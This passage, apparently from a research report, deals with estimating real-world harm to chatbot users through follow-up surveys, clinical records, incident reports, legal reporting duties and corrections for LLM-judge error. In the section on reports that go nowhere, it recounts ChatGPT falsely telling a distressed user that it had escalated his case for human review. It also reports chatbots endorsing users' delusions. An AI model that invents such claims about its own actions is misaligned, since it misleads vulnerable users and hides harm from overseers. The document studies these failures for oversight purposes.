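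| Who returns to report | Reports of regret | Reports of satisfaction | Apparent regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the regretful, 30% of the satisfied | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |
| 20% of both groups | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 30% of the regretful, 5% of the satisfied | 30 | 45 | 40% |

The true rate is 10% in every row. Collecting ten times as many transcripts would make the apparent rate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

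Returning users can also start a new chat. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not connect advice given on Monday with the user's complaint in a separate conversation on Friday. The Friday conversation might not count as a case by itself, since it may show little potential for further distortion if the user only reports a regret and gets a sensible reply.

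If an overseer knows how many users are missing, they can at least calculate the worst and best cases. Let r be the share of users who report back and h the share of those who report a harm. The share harmed in the whole group must then satisfy

r × h ≤ share harmed ≤ r × h + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing users were harmed, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. If 60% of users report back and 10% of those report a harm, the true share of users harmed could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

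The same formula works for other outcomes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants completed the follow-up. Among those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, so the figure for everyone would be between about 72%, if none of the missing participants followed the advice, and 77%, if all of them did. This range allows for missing answers but not for people who misremember or exaggerate. If only one user in a hundred reports back, as might happen with an ordinary chatbot, the range covers nearly everything from 0% to 100%.

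Foote and colleagues avoided most of this problem by measuring behaviour on Reddit, which did not require participants to return to the chatbot. A person who got irritated and closed the chat after one message still left a record of later comments.

### Conversations chosen because they ended badly

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) started with 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of a chatbot. Their chat logs contained 391,562 messages. The team selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and had newer models reply to each user message in them. An LLM judge then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, professing romantic feelings or failing to discourage self-harm.

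These conversations contain things that invented ones might never include, and researchers can use them to compare models. The judge found delusion-related behaviour in 86.2% of the original chatbot replies and 15.6% of the replies from GPT-5.4.

The logs can't show how dangerous that behaviour is. Suppose the original chatbot endorsed a delusion for all 18 people, and no one else who received such replies came to harm. The 18 logs would be identical whether the chatbot had done this for 20 users in total, 90% of whom came to harm, or for 18,000, of whom 0.1% did.

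Logs from harmed users alone also can't show that the behaviour is more common in conversations that end badly. That would require a comparison with logs from similar people who used a chatbot just as heavily and came to no harm. Without that comparison, an overseer might blame a behaviour that is just as common in harmless conversations. Such a comparison, like those in some of the suicide studies, can give an odds ratio but not the probability of harm.

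Even if the groups differed, the direction of cause would be unclear. A chatbot can strengthen a false belief, but a person who is already becoming delusional may steer a chatbot into agreeing. Both can happen in the same conversation.

Moore and colleagues narrowed the sample further by picking excerpts that showed the behaviours they wanted to test, so the 86.2% doesn't measure how often the chatbot behaved this way across the full logs. When they gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, the rate fell to 50.3%. They had expected a drop, because choosing the worst moments makes almost any second attempt look better. The original conversations may also have involved hidden instructions or memories that the test left out. The fair comparison for GPT-5.4 is therefore 50.3%, and the improvement is still large.

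The excerpts also leave out most of what came before. When the team added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues warn that a good result on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

### When the text did predict something

The strongest counterexamples come from studies with outcomes close to the conversation. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the density of the chatbot's suggestions and the subject of the conversation both helped predict whether people would follow its advice. Of the people who discussed health, 73.0% followed the advice, compared with 64.8% of those who discussed careers. A reviewer can see both the density and the subject in a transcript and use them to make a slightly better guess.

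People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot made no more suggestions than before, so a reviewer who only counted suggestions would have missed this effect.

People can follow advice without benefiting from it, and the evidence on mood depends heavily on what the conversation is compared with. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after talking with a chatbot than after journaling about the same topics, and linked the gain to how the conversation developed. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse after discussing a personal problem than after chatting about hobbies,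 but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Someone who is upset may well feel better after talking with a chatbot than after journaling, while a chat about a hobby is more cheerful than either. Neither result on mood right after a conversation shows that the person will be better off a month later.

Therapy transcripts are the main exception, because studies linked them to patients' symptoms over a whole course of treatment. The links were too weak to show much about any one patient.

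Text may still predict outcomes in some cases. Most of the trials compared groups, which can't show whether one person's conversation predicts that person's outcome. In the French experiment, for example, the people who enjoyed their conversations least might also have become the loneliest. The table includes only studies that compared features of individual conversations, or of individuals' use, with what those people did or reported.

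| Feature | What it was linked to | What it did not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility towards the chatbot | More toxic comments in the past | Change in later behaviour |
| Self-reflection | – | Change in later behaviour |
| Suggestions relative to length | Following the advice | – |
| Subject of the advice | Following the advice | – |
| Seriousness of the advice | – | Following the advice |
| Length of the chatbot's messages | – | Following the advice |
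| Number of messages from the user | Feeling of working towards shared goals | Sleep, satisfaction or leaving home |
| Days of use | Slightly better sleep, satisfaction and activity (Ash) | – |

A dash means only that the study reported no such result. The evidence in most rows is thin, usually a single study. The Reddit team decided to test hostility and reflection only after seeing that the chatbots had no overall effect.

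These tests also used simple summaries of the text, such as counts and broad categories. None used a strong current model to read the full conversations and predict outcomes for people whose results it had not seen. Foote and colleagues plan to release their anonymised conversations, which could make such a test possible. To be useful, the model would have to predict later behaviour better than the person's earlier comments do alone.

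## Choosing and collecting outcome signals

Psychotherapy clinics had to find out how people fare between conversations long before chatbot companies did. A therapist listens to a client for an hour but doesn't see the rest of the client's week, so many clinics ask clients to fill in the same short questionnaire before every session and track the scores. Researchers have studied this practice, called routine outcome monitoring, for more than twenty years. Their results give some idea of how much an outcome signal adds to what a good listener already knows.

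### Forty therapists and a questionnaire

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with predictions from the OQ-45, a questionnaire with 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and work over the past week. It takes about five minutes. Total scores run from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. A client whose score rises by at least 14 points during therapy counts as having deteriorated.

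*Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes the contest, in which 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists judged after each session for three weeks whether the client would leave therapy worse off than at the start. They knew how the study defined deterioration, and the researchers had reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate. They could not see the scores.

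Of the 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists predicted this for three clients and were right about one. Their predictions were correct for 509 clients, one fewer than if they had predicted that nobody would get worse. The one correct prediction came from a trainee. Lambert reports in *Presidential address* that the therapists correctly judged 16 clients to be worse than when they started, but did not take this as a sign of how the therapy would end.

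The questionnaire identified far more of the clients who deteriorated than the therapists did, who had identified one in 40. A statistical rule compared each client's scores with the usual progress of people who had started at a similar level, and raised an alarm when a client fell too far behind. Accounts differ on how many of the deteriorating clients it identified. The paper's abstract reports all of them by the end of therapy and 85% by the third session. For alarms based on the same three weeks as the therapists' predictions, Lambert's address gives 77% and the 2015 article gives 90%. But false alarms were common, and in Lambert's studies only about one in five clients who triggered an alarm went on to deteriorate.

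The comparison also favoured the questionnaire, because its scores were used both to make the predictions and to check them. A client who scores badly in the third week is already close to counting as deteriorated. Lambert, a partner in the company that sells the OQ-45, acknowledges the problem and would have preferred several measures from different sources. Still, the therapists knew which score they were trying to predict and had met the clients, so a reviewer with only a transcript probably wouldn't do much better than they did.

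Lambert suggests that therapists miss deterioration partly because clients hide negative reactions during sessions, and partly because asking about every area of a client's life each week would take too long. Both reasons also apply to chatbots.

### Whether the scores help patients

Clinics collect these scores so that therapists can adjust treatment. In Lambert's early trials, this looked very effective. Among clients whose progress had set off an alarm, 20.1% deteriorated when the therapist was not told, compared with 5.5% when the therapist received the alarm along with tools for working out what was wrong.

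Later results are more modest. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eleven meta-analyses. The largest pooled 58 studies and found that feedback improved symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, so the average patient with feedback ended up better off than about 56% of patients without it. The effect was barely larger for patients who were doing badly (0.17), though meta-analyses found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for these patients when therapists also got problem-solving tools.

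Many of the trials were weak. Most measured success with the same questionnaire that the therapist and patient had been discussing, so some patients may have given the answers they thought their therapist wanted. Some studies of people with very severe problems found no benefit, or even possible harm. De Jong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an alarm with no advice on how to respond can demoralise clinicians.

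Measuring outcomes routinely has a small benefit but requires few resources. Britain's National Health Service measures patients' symptoms at each session of its talking therapy programme, which is why researchers could link the typed therapy sessions at Ieso to patients' symptoms. The practice is still underused elsewhere, according to *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a 2026 review.

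### Five kinds of signal

Chatbot users have no weekly appointment, so a company has to decide when and how to find out what happened to them.

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Who is missing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question at the end of a chat | Whether the user liked the reply, and what they plan to do | None | People who just close the window | Very low |
| Follow-up survey | Mood, sleep, money or behaviour, as the user reports it | Days to months | People who opt out or don't answer, perhaps including the most unwell | Low per person, higher with reminders |
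| Reports from users and relatives | Harm that somebody noticed and linked to the assistant | Days to years | People who don't know where to report, or have nobody close to them | Low to receive, high to investigate |
| Health records | Diagnoses, admissions and whatever staff wrote down | Weeks to years | People who never seek care, and harm that isn't medical | High to set up, low per extra patient |
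| Reviews of deaths and serious incidents | The course of one case in detail | Months to years | Nearly everyone who survived | Very high per case |

A rating requested at the end of a chat is the easiest signal to collect and usually the least informative. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they found out what they had bought. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who may or may not be interested in them. The user might well rate the comforting reply "They're probably just busy" highly every time, but over several weeks it could keep them from facing the truth. A company could use the end of the chat better by asking what the user plans to do next and whether it may check back in a month.

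### Asking again later

Anderson and colleagues recommend following up with users who opt in, days or weeks after the conversation. They suggest using established scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the specific decision the user faced. For the savers, the specific question matters more because a missed rent payment might hardly change someone's overall satisfaction with life two months later. A yes-or-no question about the rent would detect it.

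The advantage of an established scale is that researchers already know how much its scores vary by accident. A standard formula gives the smallest change in one person's score that is unlikely to be measurement error:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

For the OQ-45, the standard deviation among people not in treatment is 18.57, and the reliability, based on how consistently people answer the different questions, is 0.93. The formula then gives 13.6 points, close to the 14 that Lambert uses. But when people not in treatment take the questionnaire twice, three weeks apart, their scores correlate at only 0.84. Using that figure as the reliability raises the result to about 21 points. A user whose score has risen by 15 points may just be having a bad week, although such ups and downs mostly cancel out in the average of a large group.

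The survey also needs a starting score, because a user who reports being miserable in May may have been more miserable in April. In the study of Ash by Van Swearingen and colleagues, the starting score explained far more of the variation in later answers than anything about how people used the app.

Even with a good scale, someone has to decide what counts as a bad result. *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure* found no agreed definition of failure among studies of anxiety and depression. Eleven studies counted patients who had not improved enough, while ten counted patients who had dropped out. If a chatbot company counted dropout as failure, it would include users who left because they had got what they needed.

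The wording matters too. "Have you missed a bill since 1 March?" is a better question than "Did the assistant harm you?" because users know whether they missed a bill but can't know what would have happened without the conversation. The company can then compare the answers of users who got different versions of the assistant.

### A report that went nowhere

Some users or their relatives write to the company without waiting for a survey. Relatives can often see things that don't appear in the transcript and that the user doesn't mention. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when nothing in the chat looks unsafe. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who studies chatbots and delusions, has received many messages on the subject since 2023, especially from relatives, according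 to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

Such reports are useful only if they reach someone. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. This went on for nearly a month. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, read the full log of over a million words and describes what happened when Brooks realised that none of it was true.

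Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said it was and that it had also raised a flag manually. A few hours later, he asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

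Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him. He asked for the report to go to the safety or legal team, and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes, with a suggestion to use the thumbs-down button. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had read them.

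The first failure is a particular problem for transcript review because a reviewer who read only the end of the log would see a distressed user, a request to report the problem and a confirmation that the report had gone through. The reviewer might reasonably conclude that someone was already handling it.

Adler recommends giving the assistant an accurate list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. If the assistant can't file a report, it should tell the user so and link to a form where the user can. The form should let the user attach the conversation, and a trained person should read every report of serious harm. The company should also keep reports that turn out to be mistaken, because it needs them to work out how often reports are right.

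Even a perfect reporting form would not measure the rate of harm, because the number of reports depends not only on how many people were harmed but also on how many of them blamed the assistant and how many found the form. Moving the link to a more visible place could double the number of reports even if the assistant caused no more harm than before.

### Thirty-eight Danish patients

Health records don't require the user to find and fill out a form. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, such as "ChatGTP", and found 181 matching notes on 126 patients.

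Two of the researchers read these notes independently and then settled their disagreements. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

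Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes the 38 as cases where chatbots caused harm and puts them at less than 0.1% of patients, which is roughly the result of dividing 38 by 53,974 (0.07%). Olsen and colleagues rule out reading the 38 as harm caused by chatbots or using it to calculate a rate of harm among patients.

The figure isn't a rate because nobody knows how many patients used chatbots or how many harms the staff wrote down. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI". *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that 25% to 50% of people in various surveys use chatbots for mental health, but that estimates for clinical patients are largely absent. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used one, about 13,500 people, the notes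 would have mentioned chatbots for fewer than 1% of them.

Clinical notes can miss even a large change in a patient's condition. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, picked 70 sessions at an American university counselling centre in which the client's OQ-45 score was at least 14 points worse than at the start of therapy. Therapists had recorded a deterioration in only 21% of the notes. In 41 other cases, the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, and therapists recorded it in just 32%. Some therapists may have noticed the deterioration without writing it down, but anyone searching the notes later would miss those cases too.

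The table shows how far the Danish figure could move under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of chatbot users harmed |
|---|---|
| Every patient used a chatbot, and staff recorded every harm | 0.07% |
| A quarter used one, and staff recorded every harm | 0.28% |
| A quarter used one, and staff recorded one harm in five | 1.4% |
| All 38 patients would have got just as ill without a chatbot | Could be 0% |

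The last row concerns cause. The notes don't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot, and people who are becoming manic or delusional may use chatbots more because they are ill. The researchers' criteria also covered delusions about a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which are like the delusions earlier patients had about television.

Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology, and calls the cases found so far "the tip of the iceberg". The low rate of recording makes that plausible, though the study can't show how many cases remain unfound. It does establish that clinicians are seeing patients whose illness involves a chatbot in some way, and which problems to ask about first.

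Later studies would be more useful if clinicians asked patients better questions about AI. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes asking patients how and why they use AI, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their judgment of reality and their daily life. If every patient in a service answered these questions, researchers would know how many used chatbots but would still lack the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients tell a clinician that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. In those cases, only the patient can easily link the outcome the clinic has recorded to the transcript the company holds.

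### Deaths and serious incidents

An investigator who reviews a single case using the chat log, the medical record and the family's account can work out the order of events, and sometimes find causes that the log leaves out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause of the patient's illness. Someone who read only the log, in which the chatbot agreed with the delusions, could easily have blamed the chatbot for most of the illness.

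These reviews come late and cover few cases. Sophie Rottenberg's friend found her log months after her death, and without that search nobody would have known it existed. Other cases go to court, and in February 2026 a California court combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) warns that court processes can be "lengthy and, at times, opaque", and that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, OpenAI benefits if readers reserve judgment, but the delay does affect both sides.

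Reiter points out that the UK and many other countries require reports of harm from medicines and medical devices. Many chatbot incidents instead end up in voluntary collections such as the Human Line Project, which gathers personal stories, and the larger AI Incident Database. Most people have never heard of either, so coverage is uneven. These collections can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often.

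An investigator who finds a worrying pattern in a fatal case should check whether it is just as common among similar users who survived. The same check applies to the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

### When most people don't answer

Of the five signals, only a follow-up survey lets a company choose whom to ask and what to ask, so it is the best candidate for estimating a rate. Its main weakness is that many people may not reply. Hatfield and colleagues mailed a two-question survey to 300 American psychologists, and 36 sent back usable answers.

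Suppose a company emails 1,000 people who asked how to invest their savings, and asks whether they have missed a bill since. Only 200 reply, and two of them (1%) say yes. The true rate among all 1,000 is 0.2% if none of the other 800 missed a bill, and 80.2% if all of them did. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't reply, just as it equals the share of users who never return to a chat. Emailing more people would not narrow the range if 80% of them still didn't reply.

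A rate of 80.2% is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the silent users. People who run surveys often assume, without saying so, that silent users are just like those who replied, which here would give 1%. A company could instead assume that silent users are at most five times as likely to have missed a bill. The highest possible rate would then be 0.2% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.2%. If the company publishes the factor of five, readers can dispute it.

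More answers reduce the need for such assumptions. If reminders bring in another 300 replies, six of which report a missed bill, the range narrows to 0.8–50.8%, which is still of little use.

The company would do better to choose some of the silent users at random and try hard to reach them, by phone or with a payment for their time. If it picks 100 of the 800, all of them answer, and five report a missed bill, it can estimate that 5% of all the silent users, or 40 people, missed one. Adding the two who replied at the start gives 42 people, or 4.2% of the 1,000. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 9%.

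| What the company does | Answers | Missed bills reported | Possible rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one email | 200 | 2 | 0.2% to 80.2% |
| Also reminds all 800 silent users, and 300 answer | 500 | 8 | 0.8% to 50.8% |
| Instead pursues 100 random silent users, and 70 answer | 270 | 6 | 3.4% to 27.4% |
| Instead pursues 100 random silent users, and all answer | 300 | 7 | About 4.2% |

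The last two rows leave out sampling uncertainty, which would widen both ranges. Even so, 70 answers from randomly selected people narrow the range more than 300 from a self-selected group. A company with a fixed budget should therefore survey fewer people and follow up with them more persistently.

It also helps to ask people for answers when they are already present. The counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied had a receptionist hand out the questionnaire before each session. The centre had at least two scores for 4,253 of more than 7,000 clients, and some of the others presumably came only once. A chatbot company could show its question when the user next opens the app, but only returning users would see it, so the company would still need to contact a random sample of the rest.

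When harm is rare, a few careless answers can also distort the result. The first two reports might both come from people who clicked the wrong button. A follow-up question such as "Which bill was it?" would catch most of these mistakes with little extra effort.

### Consent, privacy and what people stop telling the chatbot

Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that following users over time could become surveillance. They want the measurements to be voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy. They also argue that companies already optimise for engagement, which can shape people's lives too, and that no one audits the effect.

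Voluntary measurement can miss most users. If 10% of users opt in and half of those answer, the company hears from 5% of its users, and the other 95% could add anywhere from 0 to 95 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The people who opt in may also be unusually trusting or unusually well. A company can partly solve these problems by inviting a small random sample, explaining the purpose properly and paying those who take part. It should never count a refusal as "no harm".

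Users should be able to agree to some uses and refuse others. Someone might agree to a survey a month later but not want the company to link their answers to the conversation. Someone else might allow that link but refuse access to medical records. If the answers aren't linked to conversations, the survey can still show how users are doing on average, but not whether reviewers rated the conversations correctly.

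Protecting privacy also limits what researchers can publish. Olsen and colleagues could not describe the exact symptoms of their 38 patients, and gave no numbers for problems that affected fewer than five of them. A company that removes names from chats before reviewers see them, as Google does, protects its users but needs some other way to contact them later. A separate team could hold the contact details and send the surveys, so that reviewers see a code instead of a name with each answer.

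Users may also write less if they know someone will follow up. A user like Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT things she hid from her therapist, might not have written them if she had expected a call from the company.

If monitoring makes users less willing to mention distress, a company's figures could improve while its users are no better off. Suppose 1,000 users a week would mention suicidal thoughts, but an announcement about monitoring makes 200 of them stop. Disclosures fall by a fifth, even though all 1,000 users are as unwell as before and 200 of them no longer see a helpline number. A company could check for this by introducing follow-ups for a random half of its users and comparing how often each half mentions distress. If the half with follow-ups discloses less but its survey answers are no better, people are probably holding back.

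Clear limits may help, so before users answer, the company should tell them who will read their answers and which answers would lead someone to contact them or anyone else. A survey that asks about suicide also needs a person to read the replies promptly, because it would be hard to defend asking users whether they plan to kill themselves and then leaving their answers unread for weeks.

### What the law requires

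California's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data.

The report has to give the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. It does not have to cover what happened to anyone afterwards. The law allows "only the information listed" in the report, so an operator that followed up with its users would have to publish the results elsewhere.

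A count of notices is hard to interpret. If an operator issues 10,000 one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have more users, or it may have set its classifier to flag milder statements. One person may also have received 50 of the notices. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for similar groups of users.

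According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Both counts would have come from transcripts. The bill would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary. An industry coalition objected that the reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose models without much reducing the risk. The final law contains neither the counts nor the audits.

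SB 243 takes user outcomes into account mainly through lawsuits. A person who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The court must then examine what happened to that person, but lawsuits provide little information about other users.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve other states that passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. All twelve require reminders that the user is talking to AI. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires crisis referrals and annual filings. In California, the 2026 bill SB 1119 proposed annual independent audits, according to the California Legislature. Another bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, proposed that a human moderator review any credible message about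 a crisis before the chatbot could reply again. These duties all concern what the company does during or around the conversation.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, vetted outside researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. This right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot itself, or a search service built into it, as very large. Researchers can then request data the company already has. That might include conversations, flags and records of use, but it won't include outcomes if the company never asked its users what happened next.

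The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to report user outcomes. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. But a provider can report only the incidents it knows about. Brooks wrote to OpenAI several times about severe psychological harm and received replies about nicknames, memory settings and the thumbs-down button.

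## Using outcomes in monitoring, testing and training

A company that knows what happened to some of its users can check whether its judge finds the conversations that turned out badly. It can also use those outcomes to compare two versions of the assistant, or to train the assistant to produce better ones. The risk rises in that order, because a mistake in checking the judge leaves the company misinformed, while one in training can change how the assistant treats every user.

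### Checking a judge against what happened

Suppose an LLM judge reads a million conversations and marks 3% of them harmful. The company picks 2,000 of the million at random and finds out what happened to every user. The judge had marked 3% of these conversations too, but 5% turned out badly for the user.

| | Turned out badly | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked harmful | 30 | 30 | 60 |
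| Not marked | 70 | 1,870 | 1,940 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The judge missed 70 of the 100 bad outcomes. If the company had followed up only the marked conversations, it would have learned that half the marks were right and nothing about the 70. (A bad outcome here need not be the assistant's fault, which follow-up of individual users usually can't settle.)

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors mostly confirm a diagnosis in patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy,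 the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detects about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

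The correction is unreliable when it rests on only a few missed cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. A company that follows up 20,000 marked conversations but only 40 unmarked ones has the same problem, despite the large total.

It should also use the same method for both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better confirming test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. Phoning users whose conversations the judge marked and emailing the rest could have a similar effect, since a phone call is more likely to uncover a missed rent payment.

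### The corrected rate and its uncertainty

The simplest correction adds the judge's average error in the sample to its rate across all conversations:

corrected rate = judge's rate overall + (rate of bad outcomes in sample − judge's rate in sample)

= 3% + (5% − 3%) = 5%

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate. N is the number of conversations the judge has read, and n is the number of users followed up. Each outcome and each mark is coded as 1 or 0.

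variance = (variance of the marks ÷ N) + (variance of outcome minus mark ÷ n)

When N is one million, the first part is negligible. The second is 0.0496 ÷ 2,000, so the standard error is 0.50 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is 4.0% to 6.0%.

This is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The 2,000 outcomes alone also give 5%, with a standard error of 0.49 points. The judge is wrong so often that adding its marks at full weight brings in more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

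corrected rate = rate of bad outcomes in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

For yes-or-no outcomes and a very large N, the best weight is the share of marked conversations that turned out badly minus the share of unmarked ones that did. Here that is 50% − 3.6%, or about 0.46. With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.45 percentage points and the interval runs from 4.1% to 5.9%. In the *PPI++* simulations, the weighted estimate was essentially never worse than an estimate that ignored the predictions.

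The judge's marks help because they show when a random sample is unusual. If the judge had marked 4% of the sample but only 3% of all conversations, the sample would probably contain too many bad outcomes, and the estimate would fall from 5% to about 4.5%. By a rule of thumb that Chen and colleagues derive, the proportional reduction in follow-ups needed equals the square of the judge's correlation with the outcome, which is only 13% in this example.

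Using half the follow-ups on marked conversations, where bad outcomes are most concentrated, would widen the margin of error from about 0.9 to 1.1 points, because 97% of conversations are unmarked and most of the bad outcomes are among them. Extra follow-ups of marked conversations are worthwhile if the company wants to know how often its flags are right, as long as it weights the two groups by their true shares.

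All these intervals assume that everyone in the sample answers. If some don't, the company has to add the uncertainty about the missing users, which may be much larger.

### Using an old correction on a new model

Follow-ups are expensive, so a company may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. A formula by Rogan and Gladen, from 1978, makes this possible:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

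In the example, the judge's sensitivity is 30% and its specificity 98.4%, and the formula again gives 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula's estimate stays unbiased when the share of bad cases changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. However, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate has a smaller variance than the formula's when the sample represents the conversations of interest.

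The formula is also sensitive to small changes in specificity when the judge is weak. If the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98.4%, the corrected rate would be 1.8% instead of 5%.

A new version of the assistant can change the judge's error rates. Suppose 5% of conversations turn out badly with both the old and new versions, but the new one writes so warmly that the judge catches only 20% of the bad outcomes instead of 30%.

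| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |
| Rate the judge reports | 3% | 2.5% |
| Rate corrected with the old error rates | 5% | 3.2% |

The correction turns a small false improvement into a large one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this error grows as the denominator of the formula shrinks. On a set of biology questions, two judges each marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends first measuring the judge's error rates on each model separately, which removes much of the hoped-for saving.

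### Releasing two versions at random

The most reliable way to compare two versions of the assistant is to assign users to them at random and measure the outcome in both groups. A fall in share prices would then affect both groups of savers alike. The company should assign users rather than single conversations, because one person's conversations can influence each other and may all contribute to the same missed rent payment. It should also count everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the assistant.

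If the two versions differ in many ways, the trial shows which is better but not why. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) therefore suggests varying one response policy or memory practice while keeping the rest similar where possible.

Rare outcomes require very large trials. Suppose a company wants to detect a fall from 0.15% to 0.12%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (this is the trial's power). The number of users in each group is

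n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001199) ÷ 0.0003² ≈ 235,000

The same relative improvement, a fifth, takes far fewer users when the outcome is common.

| Old version | New version | Users needed per version |
|---|---|---|
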